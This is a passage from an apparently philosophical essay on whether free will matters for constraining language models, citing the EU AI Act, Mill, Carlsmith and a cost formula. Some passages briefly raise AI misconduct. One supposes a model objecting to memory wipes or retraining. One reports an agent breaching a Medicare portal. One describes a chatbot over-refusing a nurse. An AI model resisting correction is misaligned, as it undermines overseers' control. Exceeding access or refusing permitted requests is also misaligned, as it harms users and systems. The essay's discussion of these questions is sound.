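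The survey is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond the industry. It can't show that the worry is correct, and Ball could say that the academics grew up with the same stories as everyone else. But the origin of a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. A tobacco company might have commercial reasons to warn people about the dangers of vaping, and we would still have to examine vapers' lungs to find out whether the warning was right.

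Even if extinction is a fantasy, many of the constraints on language models are meant to prevent more ordinary harm. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who has worked in AI since the 1970s, calls the idea of machines rising up "complete and absolute nonsense" but says that near-term risks require public attention. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and treats agents as a separate case, which fits the difference that a harness with tools makes.

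Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, reaches a similar view from an incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal (Medicare is an American public health insurance programme). Korman argues that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a godlike machine. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise rejects predictions of extinction by 2030 but holds that AI already causes harm. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, explicitly distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

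Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. This worry supports some constraints even if premise 3 is true and the machine poses no danger of its own. Pharmacists lock up morphine because of what customers might do with it, and premise 4 implies that they shouldn't.

### Whether free will tracks danger

A definition of free will could still mark the point at which constraints should begin if systems became more dangerous by meeting it. The definitions considered earlier differ a good deal in this respect:

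| Free will as | Effect on danger if a system gained it |
|---|---|
| Ability to do otherwise, with the same past and laws | None, if the probabilities of its outputs stay the same |
| Self-forming actions (Kane) | Unclear, since the struggle could end either way |
| Being the ultimate source (Strawson) | None, since nothing can gain it |
| Acting on endorsed desires | Depends on the desires |
| Responding to reasons, with ownership | Could lower it, if moral reasons carry enough weight |
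| Choosing among represented options (McCarthy) | Often raises it, if the system can also act on its plans |

Replacing a pseudo-random generator with a quantum device might make a model's output undetermined, but the model would produce instructions for a nerve agent exactly as often as before. A fanatic who fully endorses his hatred is freer by Frankfurt's definition than one who struggles against it, and probably more dangerous. Responsiveness to reasons, however, may make an agent safer, for example by leading it to stop when it learns that a credit card is stolen.

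McCarthy's definition of free will is the best guide to which systems are dangerous, because a system that compares the consequences of its options can find ways to cause harm that a simpler one would miss. But there are exceptions in both directions. A chess program has free will in McCarthy's sense and is harmless. The NotPetya malware, which spread through company networks in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, copied itself and scrambled data without comparing the consequences of different options.

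People who study dangerous AI look for properties other than free will. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarizes a list from an earlier report by Carlsmith, who is concerned about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans using models of the world, and that accurately represent what they could gain by having power over people. The planning condition overlaps with McCarthy's free will. The chess program meets a version of that condition but not the other two.

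Persistence may matter as well. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a machine that completes long tasks despite obstacles must be steering the world quite strongly towards some result. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and says that it comes in degrees. A commenter objects that a system can achieve long-run goals even if none of its main components has a long-run want, as seems to happen in companies, and adds that the length of time over which something wants a result matters a lot for danger. Researchers could measure the properties both sides discuss by giving agents longer and harder tasks, without knowing whether the agents could have done otherwise.

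Some current agents may already meet McCarthy's definition of free will. If they do, a defender who adopts that definition because it tracks danger best has to accept that constraints should apply now.

### Free will as a claim to liberty

If a language model acquired free will, some constraints on it might become harder to justify. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. A lorry is not owed an explanation for its speed limiter, but a being that could direct its own life might be owed one for its constraints, and it might object to having its memory wiped or its values altered by further training. On this view, constraints are easiest to defend before a system has free will, which is the opposite of what the word-calculator argument implies.

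Accountability is a second reason for thinking so. The law lets most adults buy kitchen knives and relies on them to understand that stabbing people is wrong, or at least to fear prison. This depends on people being able to answer for what they do. With a machine that can't answer for anything, prevention has to come first. IBM's trainers reasoned the same way about management decisions.

Free will may not be enough to give a model a claim to liberty. List thinks that some companies meet functional conditions for agency and responsibility, yet few people believe that a company has a right to be left alone for its own sake. If a claim to liberty also requires sentience, a model with free will but no feelings would have no such claim. Free people also live under many constraints that protect others, which Mill's principle permits. Surgeons need a licence, for example, and drivers have to stop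 at red lights. If a model had free will, some constraints on it would therefore need stronger justification, but the grounds for the rest would remain.

For present models, the liberty at stake is that of their users. A nurse who asks a chatbot what dose of paracetamol is lethal, and is refused, has been denied information she had good reason to want. Her complaint is serious, and it would be just as serious if the chatbot had free will.

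### How lawmakers frame the question

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system must also have explicit or implicit objectives and infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Act describes autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement. A booking agent that works while its user is asleep has this independence.

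This definition of an AI system covers language models but not pocket calculators, because the drafters excluded software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act makes this distinction, which the phrase "word calculator" obscures, without reference to free will or sentience.

The duties then depend on risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A system that screens job applicants generally has to meet strict requirements and a spam filter doesn't, though the two may work in much the same way. For general-purpose models, the duties depend on capability. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the maker of such a model has to assess and reduce systemic risks. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check it. The Act shows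 only how one set of lawmakers justified constraints, and they may have been wrong.

The same approach works for particular models. Suppose a developer reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, that is, from pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. An outside evaluator who agrees should say why. The models may not be capable enough to do such harm, or the safeguards and the training meant to align them may be preventing it.

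If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as they improve. Someone waiting for signs of free will would have no reason to notice this.

### Responsibility and the cost of each constraint

The word-calculator view is more convincing about responsibility. If a model can't deserve blame, nobody should be able to escape blame by shifting it to the model. Keshet assigns responsibility to designers, deployers, users and institutions, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake on similar grounds. But people who are responsible for a thing need some control over it. A dog's owner has a good reason to keep it on a lead if he has to pay when it bites a child, and a company that is responsible for its agent has the same reason to limit what the agent can delete.

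The complaint about burdens is also partly right, because a hazard doesn't justify every measure against it. Boudry criticizes the precautionary principle, which he understands as a rule against adopting any technology that could conceivably cause serious harm. Such a rule ignores what people lose by going without the technology. One of his examples is nuclear power, where opposition to small doses of radiation kept coal and gas plants running and led to tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Another is the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

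A simple calculation brings in both sides. Let p₀ be the probability of harm without a constraint, p₁ the probability with it, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the constraint. Then

net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × H − C.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a needed file once in every 1,000 deletions, and asking for confirmation would prevent four in five of these mistakes. If a lost file costs 500 euros, each confirmation saves an average of 0.0008 × 500 euros, or 40 cents. If answering the request takes 20 cents' worth of somebody's time, the constraint is worth having. If the company keeps backups and a mistake costs only 200 euros, the saving falls to 16 cents, so the company would do better to drop the confirmations, and a user who finds them pointless may be right.

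The numbers are much harder to find for catastrophes. Robbins reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25 to 30 per cent and that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". If Pinker is right, nobody should trust the result of multiplying them by the value of eight billion lives, and a figure close to zero is no more reliable. Boudry mentions that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower version of it for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. Testing before release has an advantage over most other constraints here because it gives people better evidence about p₀ as well as preventing some harm.
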